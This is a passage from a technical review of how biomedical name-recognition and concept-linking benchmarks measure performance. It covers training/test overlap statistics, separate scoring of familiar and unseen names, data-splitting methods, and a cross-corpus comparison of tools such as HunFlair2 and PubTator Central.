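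| How much of the training material comes up in the test? | Redundancy |
| How many of the distinct test items are new? | Zero-shot ratio |
| How much of the score could come from familiar items? | Share of test *mentions* with a familiar name or concept |

For someone judging a test score, the last two rows are the ones that matter.

Redundancy and the zero-shot ratio come from Ferré and Langlais (2023), in *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains*. Sänger and colleagues define the zero-shot ratio in the same way, but the redundancy formula they used, given above, measures something different. Ferré and Langlais counted examples, meaning pairs of a name and its concept, and evidently divided by the size of the *test* set. They report a redundancy of 63.3% for NCBI-Disease, close to Kim and Kang's 62% of test mentions. The formula Sänger and colleagues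 used would give about 21% for the same corpus, so a redundancy figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

### HunFlair2's genes and diseases

Sänger and colleagues calculated both measures for HunFlair2, comparing the concepts in its training corpora with those in the corpora they tested it on. For genes, the redundancy was 0.08 and the zero-shot ratio was 0.30. The test corpus, tmVar v3, has 677 distinct genes, which is enough to work out the rest:

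- Test genes already in the training data: 677 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 474.
- Distinct genes in the training data: 474 / 0.08 ≈ 5,900.
- Jaccard overlap: 474 / (5,900 + 677 − 474) ≈ 0.08.

So 70% of the test genes were in the training data, although two of the three measures are near 0.08. Sänger and colleagues write that HunFlair2 reached a good gene score "even though" redundancy was low, but with 5,900 training genes and 677 test genes, redundancy could not have exceeded 0.11. The zero-shot ratio is the better guide, and they note that it shows most of the test genes were in the training data.

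The same calculation for diseases, where the test corpus is MedMentions, gives a very different picture:

| | Genes | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct concepts in the test data | 677 | 1,694 |
| Redundancy | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Zero-shot ratio | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Test concepts already in training | 474 (70%) | 610 (36%) |
| Distinct concepts in training (implied) | 5,900 | 1,240 |
| Jaccard overlap (implied) | 0.08 | 0.26 |

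The share of test concepts that appear in HunFlair2's training data is about twice as high for the gene test as for the disease test. Redundancy and Jaccard overlap are misleading here because both are far higher for the disease test. HunFlair2 scored better on genes, with an F1 of 76.8 against 59.4 for diseases, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

The true zero-shot ratio for diseases may be below 0.64, because Sänger and colleagues left out SCAI, a disease training corpus that has no concept identifiers. The ratio also covers only the 55.1% of disease mentions in MedMentions that they could link to the right vocabulary. The gene ratio is hard to interpret because tmVar v3 probably shares abstracts with BioRED, one of HunFlair2's training corpora. A gene can be among the 474 because it's a popular research subject or because the same abstract is in both corpora. Concept counts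 don't distinguish these cases, so the ratios would have to be recalculated without the shared abstracts.

### Biases in normalisation benchmarks

Ferré and Langlais used these measures to examine benchmarks for normalisation alone, in which a program receives the gold mentions and only has to link them. The score is accuracy, the share of mentions linked correctly. They compared NCBI-Disease with BB4, a corpus about bacterial habitats, and ran the same two programs on both.

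| | NCBI-Disease | BB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples repeated from training | 63.3% | 24.6% |
| Zero-shot ratio | 27.3% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy of BioSyn | 89.6 | 59.1 |
| Accuracy of C-Norm | 73.8 | 64.8 |

Both programs did better on the corpus with more repetition, BioSyn by 30 points. BB4 also has more ambiguous mentions (19.3%, against 4.6% in NCBI-Disease), so repetition can't be the whole reason. The programs also rank in the opposite order on the two corpora, so a developer who tested only on NCBI-Disease would have picked the weaker program for bacterial habitats.

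Removing repeated examples can create a new problem, as Ferré and Langlais describe for CADEC, a corpus of posts from a patient forum. In a popular random split of CADEC, about 60% of the mentions in each test set were also in the training set. Other researchers made a new version, Custom CADEC, with no repeated examples. But its zero-shot ratio is also 0, because every concept in the test sets still occurs in the training sets, so a program can do well on it without linking any concepts that weren't in its training data. COMETA, another corpus of forum posts, has one split where every test concept is in the training set and another where none is, so developers can measure how well a program links both familiar and new concepts.

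Test data can also leak through the list of possible answers. The full disease vocabulary for NCBI-Disease has 9,664 concepts, but the corpus uses only 751 of them. Some researchers restrict their programs to the concepts a corpus uses. When Ferré and Langlais tried this, C-Norm's accuracy rose from 73.8 to 86.3, while BioSyn's rose only from 89.6 to 90.8. The shorter list reveals which diseases appear in the test, and comparing training and test documents would not detect this leak.

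They then removed from the list the 56 concepts that occur only in the test part, leaving the 695 in the training and development parts, and BioSyn's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 79.2. So BioSyn had been linking many mentions of concepts it had no training examples for, which it could do because the vocabulary lists names for every concept, including those absent from the training corpus. A high zero-shot ratio is therefore less of an obstacle for a normalisation program with a good vocabulary than the name implies.

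Two of the other biases are unrelated to overlap but can be just as large. BioSyn's preparation of the text, which includes a handmade list of spelling corrections, added 8.3 points on NCBI-Disease and 2.5 on BB4. When a mention has several correct concepts, BioSyn's own scoring script is also more lenient than the one Ferré and Langlais used. It raises BioSyn's accuracy on BB4 from 59.1 to 65.6, which looks better than C-Norm's 64.8, but C-Norm would get 68.7 with the same script. Ferré and Langlais recommend that corpus makers keep repetition low and include more unseen concepts, and suggest scoring repeated and unseen cases separately.

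### Nine corpora compared

The largest set of overlap figures comes from Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* They compared the training and test parts of nine corpora at four levels: all the words in the text, the words inside names, whole names, and concepts. They report Jaccard overlap throughout. Their *Corpus Statistics Dashboard* also gives what appears to be the number of distinct words in each part, and with those sizes the Jaccard figure converts into the share of test items that are in the training data:

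share seen = J × (1 + |A| / |B|) / (1 + J)

The last column below applies this formula to the words in the text. The other columns are the published figures, all in percent.

| Corpus | Words in text | Words in names | Whole names | Concepts | Test words seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 41.9 | 31.5 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 59 |
| CHEMDNER | 38.4 | 26.1 | 15.0 | – | 58 |
| AnatEM | 36.0 | 32.5 | 15.2 | – | 60 |
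| JNLPBA | 35.9 | 27.5 | 6.6 | – | 78 |
| CRAFT | 34.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 24.6 | 64 |
| CellLink | 33.7 | 27.9 | 9.1 | 40.6 | 72 |
| NLM-Chem | 33.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 23.8 | 58 |
| NCBI-Disease | 28.2 | 21.8 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 78 |
| BioID | 25.2 | 19.9 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 66 |

BC5CDR has the highest Jaccard overlap for words in the text and NCBI-Disease nearly the lowest, but 78% of the test words in NCBI-Disease are in its training part, compared with 59% in BC5CDR. The two measures disagree because Jaccard overlap is limited by the difference in vocabulary size between the two parts. In BC5CDR the vocabularies are almost equal (8,721 and 8,850 words), while in NCBI-Disease the test part has 3,308 words and the training part 8,363, so its Jaccard overlap could not exceed 40%.

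About 70% of the test concepts in NCBI-Disease are also in its training data, although Leaman and colleagues take the corpus's concept overlap of 19.6% to mean that tools must generalise to "genuinely novel conceptual territory". *DNorm*, a paper about a disease-linking program, reports 670 distinct concepts in the training part and 203 in the test part. Even if every test concept were in the training data, the overlap would be only 203/670, or 30%. An overlap of 19.6% means that about 143 of the 203 test concepts are in the training data. Ferré and Langlais's zero-shot ratio of 27.3% supports this. It puts the share at 73%, slightly higher because they counted the development part as training data too.

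The same correction changes the comparison with BC5CDR. If its training and test parts contain similar numbers of concepts, as they do of words, then a Jaccard overlap of 35.9% means that 53% of its test concepts also appear in the training part. BC5CDR would then have a larger share of new test concepts than NCBI-Disease, although its Jaccard figure is nearly twice as high. Kim and Kang's counts also suggest this, since 23% of the test mentions in BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals together) have both a new name and a new concept, compared with 17% in NCBI-Disease.

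Leaman and colleagues are on firmer ground with CellLink, a recent corpus of cell types. Its overlap is 9.1% for whole names and 40.6% for concepts, and they conclude that its test names are mostly new combinations of familiar words for familiar concepts, such as "resting CD4 memory T cells". A high Jaccard overlap is easier to interpret than a low one. As long as the test set is no larger than the training set, 40.6% means that at least 58% of the test concepts are familiar. The share of familiar names is probably well below that. It would be 25% if the test part has half as many distinct names as the training part, and 42% if it has a quarter as many. (The "test" part here is really the development part, because the corpus makers haven't yet released the rest of the annotations.)

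Leaman and colleagues suggest that a name overlap of only 6.6% may help to explain why tools score relatively low on JNLPBA, since they can't rely on names they have seen. This may well be true, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of test names that also appear in the training part could be much higher. It is 31% if the test part has a quarter as many distinct names as the training part, as in NCBI-Disease, and 19% if it has half as many.

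BioID has the lowest concept overlap, at 14.2%. If its concepts are divided between the training and test parts in the same proportion as its words, about 41% of the test concepts also appear in the training part. But this figure combines several types of entity, and a type with few distinct concepts hardly affects it. BioID has only 149 distinct species in 7,949 species mentions, and the house mouse accounts for half of those mentions. If a tool's training data included the mouse but no other species in the corpus, the zero-shot ratio for species would be 0.99, yet half of the species mentions would refer to an animal in the training data.

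Repeated mentions also matter in NCBI-Disease. *SBLC*, a paper about a disease recogniser, lists 1,710 distinct names in the training part and 427 in the test part. With those sizes, the Jaccard overlap of 9.0% means that about 176 of the test names, or 41%, also appear in the training part. These names account for 62% of the test mentions, so 62% is the overlap to compare with an F1 score that counts mentions.

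## Scoring familiar and unfamiliar test items separately

When 62% of the mentions in a test set use names from the training data, a single recall figure mostly reflects performance on familiar names. An evaluator can learn more from the same test set by grouping its items by how similar they are to the training data and scoring each group separately. This requires no new annotation or retraining, so it works on a downloaded tool if the evaluator has the tool's training data. Developers can also split the data again, keeping related items together in either the training set or the test set, and retrain the model.

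### Grouping sentences by similarity

Elangovan and colleagues sort test sentences by their text. For each one, they search the training data for the closest match and record how similar the two are. They drop stopwords (words like "the" and "with"), count the remaining words, and calculate the cosine similarity of the counts:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times word *i* occurs in each sentence. If no word occurs twice in a sentence, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. For example, the test sentence "The patients developed a rash after treatment with sirolimus" and the training sentence "The patients developed severe pneumonitis after treatment with sirolimus" have 5 and 6 words without stopwords and share 4, so their similarity is 4/√30, or 0.73.

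The measure ignores word order and can miss a reversal of meaning. In a corpus of film reviews, "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" have a similarity of 1, because "not" is a stopword. But it is quick to calculate, and it finds copied and lightly edited sentences.

Elangovan and colleagues then trained BERT on each corpus's training set and scored it separately on four bands of test sentences. The table shows their results for gene names in BC2GM and chemical names in ChEMU, a corpus of patents.

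| Similarity to closest training sentence | BC2GM: share of test | BC2GM: F1 | ChEMU: share of test | ChEMU: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 19.8% | 74.5 | 0% | – |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74.1% | 82.4 | 10% | 85.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 5.1% | 87.1 | 60% | 93.7 |
| 0.75 and above | 0.9% | 78.5 | 30% | 96.7 |
| All | 100% | 81.7 | 100% | 94.1 |

F1 rises with similarity everywhere except in the top band of BC2GM. That band has only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, and many of these are fragments with no gene in them, such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." The published precision and recall fit 31 correct answers, 8 false positives and 9 misses, so the band probably contains about 40 gene mentions. Five more correct answers would have raised recall to the level of the band below. With so few mentions, a recall of 77.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 88%.

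The misses all come from the six sentences mentioned earlier, whose text is also in the training data. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that BERT hadn't learned them, but annotators may also have marked the two copies of a sentence differently. If so, a model that had learned the training copy perfectly would still lose points on the test copy. The similar numbers of misses and false positives would be consistent with this, since a name with the wrong boundaries counts as both a miss and a false positive. Comparing the labels on the two copies would show whether they differ.

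Elangovan and colleagues also divided the test sentences into four groups of equal size, and the dip disappeared. From the least to the most similar quarter, F1 was 75.4, 79.8, 82.1 and 85.9 on BC2GM, and 91.3, 93.8, 95.6 and 97.3 on ChEMU. Equal groups are safer when few items are very similar to the training data, but they don't show how similar the items are. The least similar quarter of ChEMU has similarity scores from 0.38 to 0.57, while the most similar quarter of BC2GM starts at 0.38. An evaluator should therefore report the groups' boundaries along with the F1 scores.

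### When the groups differ in other ways

A third corpus in the same study shows that such a comparison can mislead. BC3ACT tests whether a program can pick out papers about protein interactions. BERT's accuracy fell from 88.8% on the quarter of test items least similar to the training data to 77.3% on the most similar quarter, which looks as though familiar text made the task harder.

The quarters contain very different numbers of relevant papers, though. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply about 140 among the 1,500 least similar papers and about 300 among the 1,500 most similar. BERT made many false positives, but it could still get a high accuracy in a quarter with few relevant papers because it correctly rejected most of the irrelevant ones. Recall rose slightly, from 81.4% to 85.2%. Elangovan and colleagues also suspected that the class balance affected the results, since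 half of the training papers are relevant but only about one in six of the test papers are.

F1 has a related problem, because it depends on the share of positive examples. Airola and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction with evaluation of cross-corpus learning*, point out that halving the number of negative examples should roughly halve the false positives at the same recall, which raises precision and therefore F1. So before comparing groups in a classification or relation task, an evaluator should check that the groups have similar shares of positive examples. Airola and colleagues recommend also reporting the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that share. This area is the probability that a program ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

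### Grouping mentions by name and concept

For a name recogniser, grouping the mentions themselves makes more sense. Kim and Kang measured recall separately for the three groups described earlier: familiar names, new synonyms (new names for concepts in the training data) and new concepts.

Before sorting the mentions, they put names in lower case and removed punctuation, so "Breast cancer" and "breast cancer" count as the same name. A mention with several identifiers counts as a synonym if at least one of them is familiar. If the annotators found no identifier for a new name, it counts as a new concept.

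Kim and Kang trained four language models on each corpus and compared them with two dictionaries: the plain list of training names described earlier, and a longer one that also had synonyms from biomedical databases. These are some of the recall figures, in percent:

| Corpus and program | Familiar names | New synonyms | New concepts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BC5CDR diseases** | | | | |
| BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 86.3 |
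| BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 81.4 |
| Dictionary with synonyms | 96.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 67.8 |
| Dictionary of training names | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.4 |
| **BC5CDR chemicals** | | | | |
| BioBERT | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 93.1 |
| BERT | 97.0 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| **NCBI-Disease** | | | | |
| BioBERT | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 90.5 |
| BERT | 95.0 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 87.6 |

On BC5CDR diseases, BioBERT missed about 7% of the familiar names and 26% of the others. Scoring the groups separately also shows differences between models that the overall figures hide. BioBERT has the same architecture as BERT but had further training on PubMed text. Its recall was only 2 points higher than BERT's on familiar disease names, but more than 10 points higher on new ones. The overall difference is 5 points because most mentions are familiar names, which both models find easily.

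A user can also adapt these figures to other texts. Overall recall is the average of the three group recalls, weighted by each group's share of the mentions. For BioBERT on BC5CDR diseases, this gives 0.634 × 93.3 + 0.208 × 74.9 + 0.157 × 73.7 = 86.3. Suppose a sample of a user's abstracts on rare diseases has 30% familiar names, 30% new synonyms and 40% new concepts. The same model should then find about 80% of the mentions, as long as its recall within each group is the same as on the test set.

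(The shares in this calculation come from the column that Kim and Kang label "validation". The arithmetic suggests, as the mention counts did earlier, that this heading and the "test" heading are swapped. For BERT on NCBI-Disease, the "validation" shares reproduce the published recall of 87.6%, while the "test" shares give 88.6%.)

Familiar names seem to matter less in BC2GM. When Elangovan and colleagues grouped gene mentions by how similar their names were to those in the training data, BERT's recall was 84.5% in the lowest band and 87.8% in the highest. When they grouped them by the similarity of the surrounding sentence, recall rose from 81.1% in the lowest band to 90.6% in the second highest. They suggest that BERT relies on the whole sequence of words, so a familiar name alone doesn't help it much. But their groups also separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones less cleanly than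 Kim and Kang's do. The top band holds 53% of the test genes, but only 36% have an exact match in the training data, so about a third of the names in that band are merely similar. This would shrink the measured effect of a familiar name by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### New names aren't equally hard

A tool may score low on new names because they are longer, rarer or oddly spelled, rather than because they are new. It might have trouble with such names even after training on them.

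Kim and Kang's COVID-19 test gives an idea of how large this effect can be. BioBERT dates from 2019, so neither "COVID-19" nor "COVID" was in its training data. After training on NCBI-Disease, it found 45.7% of the occurrences of "COVID-19" in PubMed sentences. When Kim and Kang changed the name to "COVID" in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8%. With BC5CDR as the training corpus, the same change raised recall from 3.4% to 55.1%.

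They traced much of the problem to names made of letters, a hyphen and a number. BC5CDR has many chemicals with such names, including "MK-486" and "FLA-63", but no diseases. NCBI-Disease has one disease called "EA-2", and when they shortened it to "EA" in the training data, recall on "COVID-19" dropped from 45.7% to 11.2%. When they replaced ten abbreviations in the BC5CDR training data with invented disease names such as "IST-5", recall rose from 3.4% to 27.6%. A score on new names therefore depends heavily on which new names are in the test set. The 73.7% for new concepts in BC5CDR is an average over that corpus, and a user who cares about one new disease could get a far better or worse result.

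Abbreviations cause a similar distortion in NCBI-Disease. They make up about a third of the new-concept mentions there, compared with 7% in BC5CDR, and BioBERT found 89.6% of them. Without them, its recall on new concepts would be about 81%, almost the same as on new synonyms, so abbreviations account for most of the apparent advantage of new concepts over synonyms. The new-concept group also has only 165 mentions, so its recall of 84% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and more if the same few abbreviations keep recurring.

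One way to separate novelty from difficulty is to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, did this with five corpora, most of them outside biomedicine. For each corpus they made 55 training sets of equal size, in which the share of items with a name from the test set ranged from none to all. They trained three kinds of recogniser on each set, for a total of 825 models.

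The share of overlapping training items correlated at 0.52 with F1 on familiar names but only 0.18 with F1 on new ones, so more overlap mainly helped the models with names they had already seen. This is better evidence of memorisation than comparing easy and hard names in one test. The experiment is imperfect because training items that share a name with the test set tend to contain more names overall, so the models with more overlap also had more labelled examples to learn from.

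### Precision and F1 for new names

Kim and Kang report only recall for their groups. The gold annotation for a missed mention shows which group it belongs to, but a false positive has no gold annotation, so there is no way to tell whether to count it as an error on synonyms or on new concepts.

Babl and colleagues get around this by combining recall on new names with precision on the whole test set:

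F1 on new names = 2 × P(all) × R(new) / (P(all) + R(new))

They acknowledge that this is generous, and illustrate it with the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie". A tool marks Alice, Bob and Charlie as people, and "Alice" was in its training data. Its overall precision is 2/3. If the evaluator leaves out Alice, one of the two remaining answers is right, so precision is 1/2. (Simply deleting Alice from the gold annotations would be worse, since the tool's correct answer would then count as a false positive and precision would be 1/3.)

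The choice can greatly affect the score. BioBERT's recall on all the new disease names in BC5CDR, both synonyms and new concepts, works out at 74.4%, and its overall precision is 82.4%. The generous formula combines these figures into an F1 of 78.2 on new names, compared with 84.3 for the whole test. The model made about 820 false positives, and counting all of them against the new names lowers precision to 60% and F1 to 66. That is too harsh, because some of those false positives must be familiar names in the wrong place.

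An evaluator with the tool's output can assign each false positive to a group by checking whether the name appears in the training data. Boundary errors are still a problem because one error can count against both groups. If a tool marks "encephalopathy" where the gold annotation is "acute encephalopathy", the miss counts against the new names and the false positive may count against the familiar ones. For most purposes, it's enough to report recall for each group and precision for the whole test set.

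Babl and colleagues applied the generous formula to GENIA, a biomedical corpus. F1 fell from 79.1 to 75.9 for one recogniser and from 80.8 to 77.2 for another. The largest drop was on a corpus of *New York Times* articles, where a third recogniser's F1 fell from 94.4 to 79.5.

Separate scores can also change which model looks best. Kim and Kang tried a training method that reduces the influence of words whose labels are highly predictable. On BC5CDR diseases, it raised BioBERT's recall from 74.9% to 77.1% on new synonyms and from 73.7% to 74.7% on new concepts. Recall on familiar names fell by a point, and precision fell from 82.4% to 80.4%, partly because the model began marking fragments such as "Loss of" as diseases. Overall F1 fell from 84.3 to 83.3. A developer who looked only at F1 would reject the method, though someone searching for new diseases might prefer it.

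### Keeping documents together

In relation extraction, the worst overlap often comes from how the data is split. AIMed, for example, has no official test set, so researchers divide it into ten portions, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each portion has served as the test set. When they split it at random, entity pairs from the same sentence end up in both the training and test data.

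Airola and colleagues explained in 2008 why it is invalid to split protein pairs at random between training and test data. If a sentence states that proteins A and B both bind protein C, the words around the pair A–C are almost the same as those around B–C. A program trained on one pair can then copy its label to the other without learning anything about how papers describe binding. Airola and colleagues recommended keeping all pairs from a document on the same side of the split, and reported that Sætre and colleagues had found scores inflated by up to 18 points on AIMed.

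Elangovan and colleagues tested both kinds of split with three models, two of them older neural networks (BiLSTM and ConvRes):

| Model | F1, random split | F1, split by document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 | 13.5 |
| BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| ConvRes | 69.9 | 56.1 | 13.8 |

They had replaced every protein name with a placeholder, so the models could have memorised the sentences but not the names. The average similarity between a test item and its closest training item was 0.97 with the random split and 0.67 with the document split. The similarity of three-word sequences fell even more, from 0.73 to 0.21.

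All three models lost about the same amount, so their ranking didn't change. But comparing scores from different papers can be misleading, because the papers may have split their data differently. BioBERT with a document split scores 7 points lower than the BiLSTM with a random split, although BioBERT is the better model in both columns.

The inflation can also exaggerate a field's progress. The best result that Airola and colleagues listed in 2008 for AIMed with a proper split was 63.5, and BioBERT's 64.4 is barely higher. This comparison is rough, because researchers prepare AIMed in different ways. Airola and colleagues got an F1 of 52.4 when they ran another group's program on their own version of the corpus, whereas that group had reported 59.0. Still, most of the apparent gain from 63.5 to 77.9 disappears once the split is the same.

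Splitting a corpus by document still leaves a tool with some advantage on the test set. Tikk and colleagues (2010) split by document in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Kernel Methods to Extract Protein–Protein Interactions from Literature*, but still considered the results somewhat biased because the training and test documents come from the same corpus and share its characteristics. Only testing on another corpus removes this bias.

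### Keeping names and concepts together

Unrelated documents can name the same disease, so splitting by document does little to stop names from repeating across training and test sets. In *Deep Neural Models for Medical Concept Normalization in User-Generated Texts*, Miftahutdinov and Tutubalina (2019) addressed this repetition while linking phrases from patient forums, such as "head spinning a little", to medical concepts. They removed duplicate phrases from two corpora, CADEC and PsyTAR, and divided the remaining phrases for each concept among five portions. As in Custom CADEC, described earlier, nearly all the test phrases are then new, but most of their concepts also appear in training.

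The table compares accuracy on these custom portions with accuracy on random ones. The GRU is an older kind of neural network, and the look-up program copies the concept assigned to an identical training phrase.

| Program | CADEC, random | CADEC, custom | PsyTAR, random | PsyTAR, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.7 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| GRU | 82.2 | 66.6 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Look-up | 66.1 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 2.6 |

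The look-up program linked two thirds of the CADEC phrases correctly with the random split and none with the custom one. Miftahutdinov and Tutubalina report that BERT was 7.25% more accurate on the random portions than on the custom ones. This appears to be an average in percentage points over both corpora and two versions of the model, since averaging their table that way gives 7.26. On CADEC, BERT's lead over the GRU was 6.5 points with the random split and 13.3 with the custom one, because repeated phrases in the random split had helped the GRU more.

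Memorisation accounts for only part of the drop. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training data and makes each common phrase count once instead of dozens of times, and common phrases may be easier to link for reasons other than memorisation. A user whose forum posts are full of the same common complaints might get an accuracy closer to the random-split figure.

Babl and colleagues offer a more general method that keeps whole documents intact. They build a network of documents, connecting any two that share a name and weighting each connection by the number of shared names. Splitting the data then becomes a minimum-cut problem, in which a program called METIS divides the network into training, development and test parts of roughly the required sizes while keeping the total weight of the connections between them as low as it can.

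Suppose abstracts 1 and 2 share three disease names, abstracts 3 and 4 share two, and abstracts 2 and 3 share one. Dividing them into {1, 2} and {3, 4} cuts only the connection between 2 and 3, which has a weight of 1. Dividing them into {1, 3} and {2, 4} cuts all three connections, which have a total weight of 6.

With this method, Babl and colleagues removed all shared names from the splits of four corpora, including GENIA and ADE, a corpus of drug side effects. The method has some drawbacks:

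- It compares exact, case-sensitive names, so "Tumor" and "tumor" can end up on opposite sides, as can Motrin and ibuprofen. Using concept identifiers for the connections would fix this where a corpus has them.
- It ignores entity types. In the first GENIA split, at least one part had fewer than 20 examples of some type, and they had to change the proportions to 80% training, 10% development and 10% test.
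- If the items are single sentences, two sentences from one abstract can land on opposite sides. Joining the sentences of each abstract first prevents this.
- A common name like "cancer" pulls every document that contains it into the same part. The test part may then consist mostly of unusual documents, and the score on it could *underestimate* how well a tool does on ordinary ones.

Another approach leaves the test set unchanged and removes passages from the training data. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, study programs that list the concepts in a passage without marking where they occur. They deleted training passages until at least 30% of the test concepts were absent from those that remained. Performance on unseen concepts matters for this task because manual annotation covers so little of the vocabulary. One of their corpora, with 228 abstracts,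 contains 431 of the 18,354 concepts for human abnormalities in its reference database.

In an earlier test, such a program could hardly ever name an unseen concept exactly, and scores near zero are useless for comparing models. Liu and colleagues therefore arranged the concepts in a tree and measured how close each model came to the right branch and how far it narrowed the choice. Models trained on passages labelled by language models did better on these measures as the training data grew, but their F1 was lower than that of models trained on human annotation. The two kinds of model were tested on different sets, of 3,246 and 375 passages, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, this is another case where overall F1 and performance on new concepts support different conclusions.

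### A new split requires a new model

None of these splits helps with a tool that has already been trained. Suppose someone downloads a model trained on 1,000 of the 1,500 abstracts in BC5CDR, shuffles the corpus, and sets aside 500 abstracts as a new test set. The model will have been trained on about 333 of them. A minimum-cut split has the same problem, because dividing the corpus again doesn't change what the model was trained on.

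Retraining often takes a manageable amount of computing. Babl and colleagues report about 976 hours of computing for their experiments, a little over an hour for each of the 825 models. But retraining requires the training code and data, and it tests the method rather than the published model. If the developers trained the published model on ten corpora and the evaluator retrains it on one, the two versions could perform quite differently.

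An evaluator can group test items this way and score the model as downloaded, but the groups have to match that model's training data. Kim and Kang's groups for BC5CDR suit a model trained only on the BC5CDR training set. If a tool also learned from NCBI-Disease, some of their "new" names are familiar to it, and recall on that group would be too high. The evaluator has to collect the names and concepts from *every* corpus used in training, including the development sets if the developers trained on them. The evaluator should first remove any test documents that were in the training data, because a high score on familiar names could otherwise come from memorising those documents.

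## Testing on a corpus that none of the tools has seen

An evaluator who can't retrain a published tool can still test it on a corpus that its developers never used. To compare several tools this way, the corpus has to be new to all of them. The work goes in this order:

1. List the training and development data of every tool, and choose test corpora that are on none of the lists.
2. Search for sentences that the test corpora share with the training data.
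3. Convert the identifiers for each entity type to those of one database.
4. Decide what counts as a match.
5. Score each tool on the whole corpus.
6. Report every entity type separately, with precision and recall.

The third and fourth steps have to come before the scoring, because someone who has seen the scores may be tempted to pick rules that favour a particular tool.

Sänger and colleagues used much the same approach in 2024 for the first such comparison of tools that both find names and link them to a database. Some of their decisions about identifiers and matching changed a tool's score by more than 40 points.

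### Choosing the tools and the corpora

They began by searching Google Scholar for software that a non-expert could use with little configuration, and found 28 tools. To qualify for testing, a tool had to:

- find names and also link them
- use machine learning, at least for finding names
- cover genes, diseases, chemicals and species
- need no extra licence

BERN2, bent, PubTator Central, SciSpacy and the team's own HunFlair2 qualified. Some popular tools did not. Stanza finds names but doesn't link them. cTAKES, a clinical tool with more than 2,000 citations, relies on rules and requires a licence for UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The results are therefore a poor guide to software for hospital notes.

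Besides being new to every tool, the test corpora needed both names and identifiers. The identifiers also had to belong to a database that all the tools support, or convert to one. Few corpora meet all of these conditions. The team had to leave out cell lines altogether, because they knew of only two corpora with linked cell lines, BioID and JNLPBA, and at least one tool had been trained on each. They settled on three corpora, which together cover four entity types:

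| Corpus | Texts | Mentions used | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMentions | 4,392 abstracts | 19,199 chemicals | 2,531 |
| | | 19,298 diseases | 1,694 |
| tmVar v3 | 500 abstracts | 4,059 genes | 677 |
| BioID | 13,697 figure captions | 7,949 species | 149 |

BioRED, one of HunFlair2's training corpora, shares text with tmVar v3, as the way it was assembled suggested. In the appendix to the preprint of their paper, Sänger and colleagues report that they compared HunFlair2's training corpora with the test corpora sentence by sentence. They found that 2,172 of 6,755 sentences overlapped between BioRED and tmVar v3, and removed the overlapping sentences and documents from the training data. There is therefore little reason left to suspect that shared abstracts inflated HunFlair2's gene score. However, exact matching misses sentences that differ by a single character, and the team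 describe no such check for the other four tools.

A corpus can be new to every tool and still be a poor test for a particular user. Leaman and colleagues describe corpora as measuring instruments, and argue that a score is hard to interpret without comparing the corpus with the texts the tool is meant for. The original makers of the tmVar corpus, for example, looked for abstracts that report new human mutations. As a result, about 96% of gene mentions in tmVar v3 refer to human genes, so someone who studies mice will learn little from a gene score on this corpus.

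### The scores

These are the F1 scores for finding and linking names, under the matching rule described earlier.

| Tool | Chemicals (MedMentions) | Diseases (MedMentions) | Genes (tmVar v3) | Species (BioID) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunFlair2 | **54.11** | **59.37** | 76.75 | 49.66 | **59.97** |
| PubTator Central | 32.05 | 42.03 | **86.02** | **58.90** | 54.75 |
| SciSpacy | 36.32 | 41.85 | – | 37.14 | 38.43 |
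| BERN2 | 43.37 | 48.54 | 43.96 | 14.35 | 37.56 |
| bent | 42.57 | 47.20 | 0.54 | 10.35 | 25.16 |

HunFlair2 has the highest average score, but PubTator Central did better on genes and species. For genes alone, PubTator Central is the better choice. It found 82% of the gene mentions and 90% of its answers were right, compared with 79% and 75% for HunFlair2. On species, 82% of PubTator Central's answers were right, but it found only 46% of the mentions, which would be a serious problem for someone who wants a complete list.

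The averages are less useful than the separate scores because they give each entity type equal weight, which few users would want. SciSpacy's average also covers only three types, because it doesn't link genes. On those three types, HunFlair2 averages 54.4, PubTator Central 44.3, SciSpacy 38.4, BERN2 35.4 and bent 33.4. The tools rank in the same order as before, but bent is 5 points behind SciSpacy instead of 13.

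bent's score of 0.54 on genes comes from a single systematic fault. It kept choosing genes from the wrong species, and linked every mention of the human gene BRCA1 to the capuchin monkey's version. At finding gene names it did well, with an F1 of 82.3. A user who needs names without identifiers would be badly misled by bent's average.

The team that ran this comparison also built the tool with the highest average, and they chose the corpora and the rules. PubTator Central's lead on two of the four entity types suggests that these choices didn't favour their own tool much. They also published their code, so anyone who prefers different rules can rescore the tools.

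### Converting the identifiers

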